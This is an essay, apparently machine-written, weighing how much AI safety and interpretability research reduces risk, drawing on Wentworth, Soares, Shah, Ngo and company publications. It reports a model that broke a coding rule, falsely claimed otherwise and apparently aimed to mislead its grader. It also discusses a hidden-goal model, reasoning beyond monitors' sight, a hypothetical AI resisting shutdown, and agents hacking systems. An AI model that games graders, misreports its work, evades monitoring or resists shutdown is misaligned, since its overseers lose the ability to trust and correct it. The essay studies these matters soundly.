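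The tool raised a more serious concern during the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had used a programming shortcut that its instructions prohibited, and had added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to misleading that grader.

The tool often makes things up. For example, it may describe a text about Korean history as mentioning a source that does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur over several words and to confirm them by other means. They also had AI agents investigate the model from the earlier experiment, which had a hidden goal. Agents with the new tool found the cause of the model's bad behaviour more often than agents without it. They could also succeed without access to the training data, which had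 made the original experiment too easy.

In the May 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh cites this tool in an argument against Google DeepMind's approach. Interpretability can aim to understand a model or to improve some practical measure, and Yogesh thinks the second aim tends to displace the first. Researchers then do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but their methods have to compete with simpler ones that don't require it. Projects continue because they improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. On this view, the tool may fail at both aims, because nobody can trace its descriptions back to particular parts of the activation, and the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had.

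The objection is strongest where the tool is most important, because nobody can directly check whether a model privately suspects a test in the way they can check whether a training example contains an untranslated answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence. Their measure of suspicion rose on tests and fell when they made the tests more realistic. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. The measure is therefore useful for comparing groups of conversations, but a developer should not rely on it to judge a single conversation.

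There is less evidence that practical measures are crowding out understanding across the field. Google DeepMind thinks most interpretability researchers still prefer curiosity-driven work, and OpenAI has continued to do ambitious interpretability research.

### If models stop showing their reasoning

The strongest competitor to interpretability in recent years has been simply reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because it lets developers watch for bad intentions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team often tries this method first and has been pleasantly surprised by how much it can learn from it.

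That advantage may not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a May report for the UK AI Security Institute, examined how AI systems might become harder to oversee as they grow more capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that today's standard designs cannot reason at length without writing the steps down, but that other designs might reason at length in a form nobody can read. It recommends that developers prefer designs that have to reason in text until interpretability can offer similar insight.

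If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, interpretability will have more counterfactual impact, because developers will have fewer other ways to find out what a model is doing. But its methods won't work any better. Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words, but finds the problem hard to study productively now because it doesn't know what such models will look like.

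## How researchers drift into irrelevant work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of its SAEs without knowing how low it had to be. The team must have known the idea of a path to impact, since Nanda, who runs it, had once listed 19 of them. Researchers have several explanations for how capable people end up in this position. Most are based on observations of colleagues, and hardly anyone has tried to measure how often it happens.

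### Copying what others do

Rohin Shah, quoted in Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, describes the simplest way researchers drift into irrelevant work. People enter an area, look at what others are doing, and spend a few minutes or possibly hours working out why anyone would do it. Shah thinks this is a great way to start and did the same. But people then carry on for years without updating their account of how the work leads to the outcome they want, or looking for flaws in that account. Shah suspects that, as a result, much of their work has only a small fraction of the value it might have had.

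An account of how research will have impact can be right at the start and later go out of date. Suppose a student begins work on a safety method because no company is interested in it. Two years later, every large company has a team working on it for commercial reasons. The student's counterfactual impact has almost disappeared, although the research itself hasn't changed.

The best evidence for Shah's observation comes from robustness research. Dozens of papers kept the small-change setting that Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant as a toy problem, and often justified it with the unconvincing example of the altered stop sign. We would expect this if researchers copied the problem without thinking much about the reason for it. But this is only one subfield, and some of those researchers may have had better reasons than the ones they published.

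### Why more people stay with tractable problems

A field can also drift when nobody in it is careless. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field is streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is tractable when the important problem lies elsewhere. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth assumes that the field has picked the wrong problems, but his explanation of how people gather around easy ones doesn't depend on that assumption.

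Alice and Bob are imaginary newcomers to alignment research with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something, but not whether it matters.

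Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose a tractable one, and that each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough output to continue. After two years, 2 people would remain on the hard problem and 32 on the tractable one.

| | On the hard problem | On the tractable problem | Share on the tractable problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 10 | 40 | 80% |
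| After two years | 2 | 32 | 94% |

These figures would be the same whichever problem mattered more. The ratio between the groups quadruples every year because 80% is four times 20%. If the rates were closer together, the ratio would grow more slowly. With rates of 60% and 70%, about 68% of those who remained after five years would be on the tractable problem.

New arrivals weaken this effect. If 100 people joined every year, split evenly between the two problems, and the original rates still applied, the field would settle at about 63 people on the hard problem and 250 on the tractable one. About 80% would then be on the tractable problem, but some people would always be working on the hard one, most of them in their first year.

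The model shows that the number of people working in an area is poor evidence that the area is worth working in. This makes the copying that Shah describes more harmful. A newcomer who arrives after two years sees 32 people on one problem and 2 on the other, and may reasonably assume that the 32 have good reasons for their choice. The model doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, however, and Wentworth grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. If nobody can make progress on the hard problem, Alice is right to leave it, and she may do more good in governance.

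Testing this model would require following a group of newcomers and recording who changed problems and why, which nobody seems to have done. Counts of papers can't confirm it. Silva and Oduro found far more papers on interpretability than on the topics closest to catastrophe, which is roughly what this kind of selection would produce. But the same gap could arise if few people had ever tried those topics, or if the people who did published elsewhere.

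### Turning away from the hard part

Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because individual newcomers also seem to drift towards easy problems. A third character, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice and notices a deep difficulty in it. Suppose an AI guards a vault, and its owners check on it through a camera. If the AI can put a picture in front of the lens, the owners will see nothing wrong, so they can't correct the AI. Any training based on what the camera shows will also teach it the wrong thing.

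Carol wonders for a moment whether someone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, which Wentworth considers the core of the problem. But she sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she goes back to something easier. Any justification comes afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the question, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

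Carol's reasons might be correct, which is a difficulty for this account. Someone who had thought hard about near-term systems and concluded that those systems could do the rest would say the same things. Wentworth treats the details of the reasons as unimportant, because a person who loses one will find another, and admits that this is unfair to the researchers. But setting the details aside leaves an outsider with little way to tell Carol from someone who chose well. It may help to ask whether a researcher ever worked on the hard version of the problem and where they got stuck, which Alice could answer.

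Readers of the post disagreed about whether researchers behave like this. One doubted it, partly because pointing out a new difficulty wins respect in the field. They thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the large problem, and would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help, but said academia and MATS might be different. Another commenter was sure it happens, and recalled people saying openly, years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing something tractable or comfortable. These estimates are weak evidence because the commenters know different people and have different ideas of what matters.

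One participant in the discussion had often told researchers why their direction was insufficient, and found that they rarely disagreed. They replied that the work might still be one useful part of a larger solution. They held on to the belief that their research was valuable, rather than that it would solve alignment. The participant answered that it is hard to show that work will be a useful part of a solution when nobody knows what the rest of the solution looks like, and that these researchers had not done the work to show it.

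Wentworth reports that when people at a workshop tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt, they apparently made Carol's first move very reliably, adding an assumption and declaring the level impossible without it. The account is second-hand, and a puzzle takes only an afternoon, unlike most research. It makes the behaviour more plausible, but doesn't show how common it is among researchers.

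Wentworth also thinks a lack of skill explains much of the drift into irrelevant work. Many newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Wentworth thinks most science and engineering undergraduates don't know enough to find a starting point on the core problems, while people at about the level of a physics postdoc often see one immediately. If that's right, telling Carol to be braver won't help her much. But Wentworth's evidence is personal experience, including impressions of the people at one theory conference.

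### Careers

Even researchers who want to work on the hard part have to earn a living. Rogers-Smith estimated in 2022 that a student needed very roughly one first-author workshop paper, and one paper at a leading conference as about third author, to have a decent chance at a top-20 PhD programme in machine learning. A student can meet that standard without having to explain how either paper would reduce risk. Rogers-Smith also thought students probably could not publish conceptual alignment work, the more philosophical kind, during a PhD.

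Safety is now a respectable subject for conference papers. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences, and that they overtook AI ethics papers in number in 2025. This helps people with bad safety projects as much as people with good ones. Some topics also suit universities better than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that academia may be a good place for interpretability because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models, and because the work is well suited to papers. That could help explain why interpretability is the largest safety topic at conferences, but nobody has shown that authors chose it for these reasons.

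A PhD can then tie someone to one subject for years. Rogers-Smith tells applicants to find out whether they could change topic, because it's quite common to want to. A student who loses faith in a topic halfway through may have already written several chapters under a supervisor who works on nothing else, so finding a new reason to continue is much easier than starting again.

People who leave alignment to build skills face a similar temptation when it is time to return. Rogers-Smith gave no figures for how many never do, and no one seems to have collected any since.

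Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had warned of a similar problem in *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018), which is about sending people who care about safety into ordinary AI research. He was less worried that they would speed up AI than that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work was relevant to safety. Companies and departments would then fill up with concerned people, and everyone would assume that somebody was dealing with the problem, even though "just standing nearby", as Critch put it, doesn't make a dangerous technology safer.

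Critch had seen this in other fields. Some environmentalists said they were working on climate change but were studying the roots of a fairly arbitrary species of tree. Some political scientists who worried about nuclear war were extending an obscure theorem about voting that they didn't expect anyone to use. When Critch asked how the work would help, they said it seemed relevant somehow, or gave a chain of maybes and added that defending its relevance wasn't their job. Some climate scientists, by contrast, had estimated their own chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon dioxide from the air. Critch thought this approach was much better, even though the project sounds far less likely to succeed.

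He had no objection to society paying for the study of tree roots, as long as everyone understood that it was paying for intellectual freedom. Critch's advice to beginners follows from this. They should choose projects that help them understand safety, without claiming that the results will help anyone else, and start to consider the effects of their work on the world only when they are ready to contribute. This might also make it easier to leave a project later, because a student who has always described a classifier for blurred photographs as practice doesn't have to defend it as anything more.

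People also get little credit for what they decide not to do. In the comments on *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS described a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps. The group published none of these ideas because they would have advanced capability, and went back to theory. According to the commenter, ACS then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and might have become larger and more famous if it had pursued the ideas. Nobody can check whether it would have, but the incentive to pursue such ideas is real.

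The same commenter thought that most people can't keep turning down money and status for long. Usually their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't knowingly choose to do harm for pay. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people invent better justifications. Another commenter replied that the choice is easy for anyone who keeps in mind that AI might kill them and everyone they love. The first agreed that some people can do this sensibly, but claimed to know only tens of such people.

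### Pressures on safety teams

Researchers on a company's safety team are free of some of these pressures. They have a salary and don't need to change subject to work on safety. But their employer also sells AI models, and has its own reasons to prefer some accounts of the risk to others.

Wentworth illustrates this with a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam may want it for show, or he may be sincerely worried but bad at noticing his own rationalisations. He consults two respected thinkers: Eliezer, who believes that alignment is very hard and that racing is incompatible with it, and Paul, whose views could, at a stretch, support racing in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's views, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing more than Paul himself does. The researchers Sam hires then work within a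 theory that he chose because it was convenient, although each of them may be honest.

The names plainly refer to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and Ngo's first-hand account partly fits the story. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 inside OpenAI, but Ngo can't find any public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there. Outsiders who saw that Christiano was thoughtful and had made good predictions counted this in favour of OpenAI's strategy. Ngo says that he and most of OpenAI's other alignment researchers did no better.

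Ngo says that he himself joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. He recently discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He now calls his past self sycophantic. In 2022 or 2023, he heard Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would be good for safety, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo accepted this until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. He now thinks he had flinched from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value.

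Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. Ngo often writes about how incentives distort people's thinking, but still failed to allow for this distortion when accepting an offer from Resolution, an organisation that presents itself as doing alignment work. In a separate post, Ngo says it was a significant mistake to accept without thinking much more carefully about how joining might be bad.

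These memories come from one person, Ngo, who uses them to support a general argument against the field. They deserve some weight because he was there and several of them embarrass him. They are better evidence of how people at OpenAI reasoned about the company than of whether any particular safety project was useless.

### What the companies publish

If product needs shape what safety teams work on, the teams' publications might show it. Delaney and colleagues collected the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how much each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models.

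| Area | Papers | How it affects the company's products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | May lead indirectly to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows customers to use models where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | May reveal ways to make models more capable |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
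| Models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | Little direct benefit |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 0 | Little direct benefit so far |

The remaining seven papers were on honesty, safer designs and removing dangerous knowledge. Work on human feedback was by far the most common, as one would expect if companies favoured research that improves their products. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to prefer nearly ready methods over speculative ones such as debate, because the benefits come sooner.

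Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. It came second even though its commercial benefits are uncertain, and most of the papers were from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues think this may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than business incentives, though impressive interpretability work helps a company hire. They also expected little growth in companies' incentive to study models trained to misbehave, yet Anthropic made the model with a hidden goal on which researchers later tested SAEs. Commercial incentives seem to influence what safety teams do without determining it.

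The count leaves out unpublished work. This matters most for robustness, where companies may not publish because describing their defences could help attackers. The count also doesn't establish that any of the papers lacked a path to impact, since a method that improves a product may also reduce risk.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition and makes a different complaint. It examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once AI is in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or copyright.

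Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reason not to study harm that their own products cause, because the findings could hurt sales or bring lawsuits. This fits the worry about product needs, since a company may gladly pay for research that makes a chatbot more helpful but be much less keen on research into whether the chatbot manipulates people. But the small gap between companies and universities suggests that commercial incentives aren't the only cause. Strauss and colleagues also blame outsiders' lack of access to the data.

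### What departing staff have said

Several people have left AI companies with public warnings. Steven Adler said when he left OpenAI that AI labs were taking a risky gamble. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team meant to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). The team reportedly never got the 20% share of computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

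In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Sharma's letter mentioned constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). But Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026), so it isn't clear whether those pressures affected the team's research.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention, but it is weaker evidence about safety teams. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026) reports that Coxon had specialised in pretraining, the stage when a model acquires its basic knowledge. He had been at Anthropic for four months and had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity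 Vested* (2026) reports that he worried pressure to move fast could make teams cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is a serious admission from someone in his job, and it shows that at least one senior safety researcher was willing to contradict the impression that his employer had the situation under control.

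David Robinson knew OpenAI's safety work much better than Coxon knew Anthropic's, having overseen the safety reports for 12 of the company's most advanced models over three and a half years. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* (2026) quotes the essay Robinson published on leaving in October 2026. In it, Robinson complains that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care and trusts itself to solve problems as they arise. Robinson wanted new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, and wanted it before anyone builds those models. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* (2026) reports Robinson's view that stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies.

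None of these people said that their team's research was irrelevant. They mostly complained about how their companies make decisions, which affects whether anyone acts on a result. Public resignations also come from the least satisfied people, so they are weak evidence about typical staff. But the silence of earlier leavers is also weak evidence that they had no complaints, because from at least 2019 OpenAI made departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. The public only learned of this in 2024.

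Open disagreement may still be risky. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, and the Associated Press reported in October that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

### What a safety team makes possible

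Safety teams can also do work that is very hard elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers could alter the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release because their company was training it. Constitutional Classifiers++ could measure its system's refusal rate on real traffic for the same reason. An outside researcher with a better idea might have had to test it on a smaller model and hope that someone at Anthropic read the paper.

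Product needs can help keep safety research relevant. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, the interviewer suggested that companies had little practical use for safety research when their models mostly played Go or predicted protein shapes. Now that people could misuse the models, the interviewer said, DeepMind might need the safety team's work before it could release a product. Shah agreed. When a release depends on a safety team's work, the team no longer has to persuade its colleagues to take an interest.

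OpenAI made a similar case in its response to Robinson, saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. For example, on 28 September 2026, a few days before Robinson's essay appeared, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Whatever the company's other faults, the people who built those tests affected what it released.

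A former employee's account, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), describes a company that changes direction quickly when it learns something new and then commits fully to the new direction. That could help a safety team with an urgent finding, but it could also mean that a team halfway through a three-year project finds that nobody wants the result any more.

When a safety team's researcher works on a commercially useful method, the company is more likely to adopt it, but someone else is also more likely to have developed it anyway. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to have less reason to pursue research on power-seeking, because some ways of preventing it would also make models less able to carry out long, complicated tasks. A researcher who works on power-seeking is therefore less likely to duplicate what others would have done, but will have a harder time getting anyone to use the result.

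## Must research address the hardest problem or show its use in advance?

Anyone who asks for a path to impact assumes that researchers can tell, at least roughly, which work would reduce the risk. Two groups of critics object to this request for nearly opposite reasons. Wentworth and several others believe that the hard part of alignment is already known and that almost everyone is working on something else. Ngo believes that nobody can tell in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and that demanding a path therefore steers people away from such discoveries.

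### Why most alignment research might be irrelevant

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out much of Wentworth's side of the case in two essays in 2022. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The danger comes from AI systems far more capable than today's.
2. When a system reaches that level, its abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour will not.
3. Research that doesn't deal with this change won't prevent a catastrophe.
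4. Most alignment research doesn't deal with it.

If all four are true, most alignment research fails at the same step, because its results won't carry over to the systems that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a similar view, as does Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the problem and wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*.

Soares doesn't consider the problem extraordinarily difficult. He compares it to mastering an ordinary scientific field, which people have done many times, and says he is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody is trying.

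### A sudden jump in ability

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. People often reply that a larger organisation, such as a government, would by then have a slightly weaker AI and could keep the first one in check. Soares answers that humans left every other species behind quite abruptly, and that no animal comes close to our machines in speed or carrying capacity. But this is a single example, and humans may have pulled ahead because they invented culture, an advantage that an AI could not gain over people who already have it. Soares ends by remarking that people who don't believe in the hard problem are sure not to tackle it, which is true but isn't evidence that the problem exists.

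The second step also relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not because they aimed to leave descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand how reproduction works, they invented condoms instead of making reproduction their goal.

Soares thinks an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its aims do because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. A system that learns those lessons in one place can use them everywhere. Nothing similar moves its aims towards what its developers want, since it can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal. Suppose a company trains an AI in video games to let certain characters switch it off, and this works well. A much more capable version might realise that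 it will achieve more of whatever it wants if it stays on. It would then use its skill at planning to avoid being switched off, despite the training.

Researchers have several replies. Soares wrote out some of them himself as imaginary conversations with colleagues, warning that he might be misrepresenting their views. One reply is that natural selection involved no deliberate effort to make humans care about their descendants, whereas developers can look for bad aims and train against them. Soares says he has considered many clever training methods and can already see why they would fail. Another reply is that if developers could score an AI by what people really want, every step of training would make it both more capable and better behaved. Soares objects that this assumes all the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what people can do comes from textbooks, not genes, and an AI might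 also gain abilities outside training.

This prediction is hard to test before the jump. Soares expected models to improve on measures of alignment in the meantime, and expected those improvements to give people false confidence, so he wouldn't count them as evidence against him. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. But he also wrote that he might change his mind if systems passed certain levels of capability with no sharp break, although he couldn't say which levels. Models have become much more capable since 2022, and Soares's critics can reasonably count the lack of such a break in their favour, though they can't say how much it should count because he named no level.

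### Whether other work still helps

In the second essay, Soares argued that other people's plans each missed the hard part. One plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares asked what would keep it truthful after the jump in capability. He argued that keeping a very capable AI aimed at any goal, even making as many diamonds as possible, would already be an enormous advance, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond.

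Another plan was to train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. Soares thought this system might stop understanding the AI just when the AI's abilities jumped. If the second system kept up, developers would have to keep it honest too. The same objection applies to the popular hope that safe early systems will help people supervise later ones. The objection is serious if the later system is suddenly far ahead, but much less so if each generation is only a little more capable than the one checking it.

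Soares doesn't fully accept the third step. He says a solution to the hard part is necessary but not sufficient, approves of people working on other real problems, and wants far more effort to go into interpretability. Some current research helps other people see the risks of AI, which may help slow its development. Benson-Tilsen thinks really good work of this kind may be significantly more important at present than actual alignment research. A project could therefore have a good path to impact without being what Benson-Tilsen calls alignment research.

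Wentworth is stricter. When a commenter named four areas as promising, including scalable oversight and reward models that hold up under heavy optimisation, he called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, even indirectly. He conceded that some of the work might be useful as propaganda for the political cause of AI safety.

Shah rejects the third step outright. In an exchange with Ngo in December 2025, he wrote that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, meaning partial improvements that don't aim at a deep understanding of intelligence. His examples included reading a model's written reasoning and controlling untrusted models. He thinks any of these approaches could be what prevents a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody would know in advance that the problem was solved. Nanda agreed. He doesn't expect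 anything to "solve" alignment, but thinks partial measures can greatly reduce the risk.

Shah supported this with a simple model of how success depends on effort. Suppose the chance P of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x stands for everything that makes success more likely. A small increase in x raises P, the chance of success, by an amount proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%. The same small improvement is therefore worth about 25 times as much to someone who thinks the odds are even as to someone who is nearly certain of disaster.

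This fits the strictest critics, who mostly expect disaster, but not Ngo, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still doubts that partial measures reliably help. Shah found that combination odd and thought it would require an unusual belief, such as that people have almost no ability to tell which steps are improvements. Ngo does say something close to that. He is unsure whether human feedback, tests for dangerous abilities and nearly all governance work are good, bad or neutral on balance.

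Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* raised a different objection, drawn from the history of AI. For years, some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that learned grammar without meaning. They were partly right about the weaknesses, yet building larger networks led to far more capable systems. Wentworth accepted that a field can make progress when 90% of its work is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work gets the most attention. A commenter replied that the same was true in AI, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the paper that showed how performance improves with scale.

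This shows that confident critics can be wrong about what real progress looks like. It's less reassuring about alignment than it first appears, because anyone with enough computers could train a larger network and see whether it was better, while researchers can't try an alignment method on a far more capable system until one exists.

The fourth step, that most research avoids the hard part, depends on what the hard part is. Wentworth assumes this claim because, he says, a full defence would run to hundreds of pages. One critic complained that people who share his worries repeat their central objection without discussing the details of the research they dismiss, so newcomers can't learn from it. Soares's review is more useful because he says what each plan lacks. He judged that one plan, Wentworth's theory that very different minds share a common format for concepts, would address the hard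 part if it succeeded. He added with regret that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts the fourth step, agreeing that very little research reaches the core difficulties, but draws a different lesson. It points out that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, and expects alignment to progress the same way, with little help from sophisticated theory.

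### If current methods are enough

Some researchers now doubt that much of the hard part is left. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit an AI safety job in December 2025, telling the magazine Transformer that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

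Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change of mood. The first is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they understand human values fairly well before anyone tries to instil them. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever do this. The second is that progress has been gradual enough for developers to make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue, because new models are so expensive and improve so slowly during training that none will gain a decisive lead.

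If this is right, speculative research has very little counterfactual impact. Someone might spend ten years developing a correct theory of how minds form goals, one that applies to every future system, but ordinary methods would already have solved the problem. Soares and Garriga-Alonso would therefore reject opposite kinds of alignment research.

Soares would reply that understanding human values was never the difficulty, since humans understand what natural selection favoured and still use contraception. He would find it harder to dismiss the evidence of gradual progress.

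Several people who work on practical methods also think the optimists go too far. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger agreed that supervising systems smarter than people is the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that simple methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that many things start to break once models are far beyond human ability. All three accept a good part of Soares's second step while working on methods that he thinks avoid it.

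These interviews took place before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. The incident shows that existing methods weren't adequate for the models in use at the time. But Garriga-Alonso thinks the world can survive and learn from this kind of failure, so the incident doesn't refute his view.

Much work remains even if the optimists are right about the risk. If the chance of extinction is 5%, a project that cut it by a tenth would lower it by half a percentage point, a huge effect for one piece of research. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on effort and could fall to 7% with strong political will and investment. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* (2026) takes a middle position. It suggests that aligning superhuman AI might not be extremely hard, gives 10–20% as a guess at how much of the work is done, and concludes that the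 field is still not on track to finish in time.

### The case for curiosity

Ngo objects to the way researchers choose their work. He was replying to the December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would now concentrate on practical problems that matter for safety. Ngo was sceptical of the team's talk of theories of change, of having the most impact and of work producing results within ten years. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that might work within a decade.

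His argument needs three claims:

1. The most important discoveries had effects that nobody could have predicted.
2. Making advanced AI safe needs, or would greatly benefit from, a discovery of this kind.
3. People who choose projects by their expected consequences are less likely to make one.

Ngo's argument is hard to reconcile with the hard-problem argument, although critics often use both against the same research. Wentworth wants people to work on a known bottleneck, but if Ngo is right, the most valuable work may not appear to address any bottleneck until it is finished.

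Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI risk, accepted the third claim, that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that reasoning about impact can steer people away from them. But Dai suggested that curiosity had also driven most AI progress, at least until commercial motives took over, and so had helped create the danger. Dai would therefore hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and suspects that some of Dai's own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good.

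Ngo answered that early AI researchers did try to understand thinking. On his account, deep learning took over when the field put that goal aside to improve scores, which were easier to measure. He conceded that it's easy to make history fit such a theory.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Chris Potts of Stanford lists findings about how models work internally that later led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers developed a way to see which parts of an image a network responded to, and used it to build a record-setting image classifier. Such cases support Ngo's claim that understanding turns out to be useful. But the uses Potts lists are mostly gains in capability, which supports Dai's worry. Soares expects this to be the usual pattern. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that people have to understand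 an AI better to aim it, and that somebody nearby will use the same understanding to make it more capable.

Shah and Nanda disagree most with the second claim. If partial measures can greatly reduce the risk, the field can do a lot of good without a Newton. Nanda said he didn't know whether a massive change in understanding would reduce the risk even more or just waste a great deal of time.

The third claim is partly about self-deception. A long chain of reasoning about consequences gives people many places to insert a convenient assumption, as some safety researchers did when they argued that faster progress would make AI safer. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, has raised a subtler problem about effective altruism, that people who try to calculate the good they do tend to choose things they can measure. It's hard to see how writing Hume's *A Treatise of Human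 Nature* would have scored well in such a calculation.

Dai replied that good strategy takes a lot of reasoning about consequences because the world is too complicated, and changes too fast, for people to rely on fixed habits. When Ngo asked for cases in which such reasoning had gone well, Dai struggled to think of really good ones and blamed this on how bad people are at it. Ngo pointed out that if people are very bad at something, that is a reason to prefer strategies that don't depend on it. Ngo's point is reasonable, but it doesn't show that curiosity works better. A researcher who enjoys a subject can deceive themselves just as easily by saying that its use will become clear one day.

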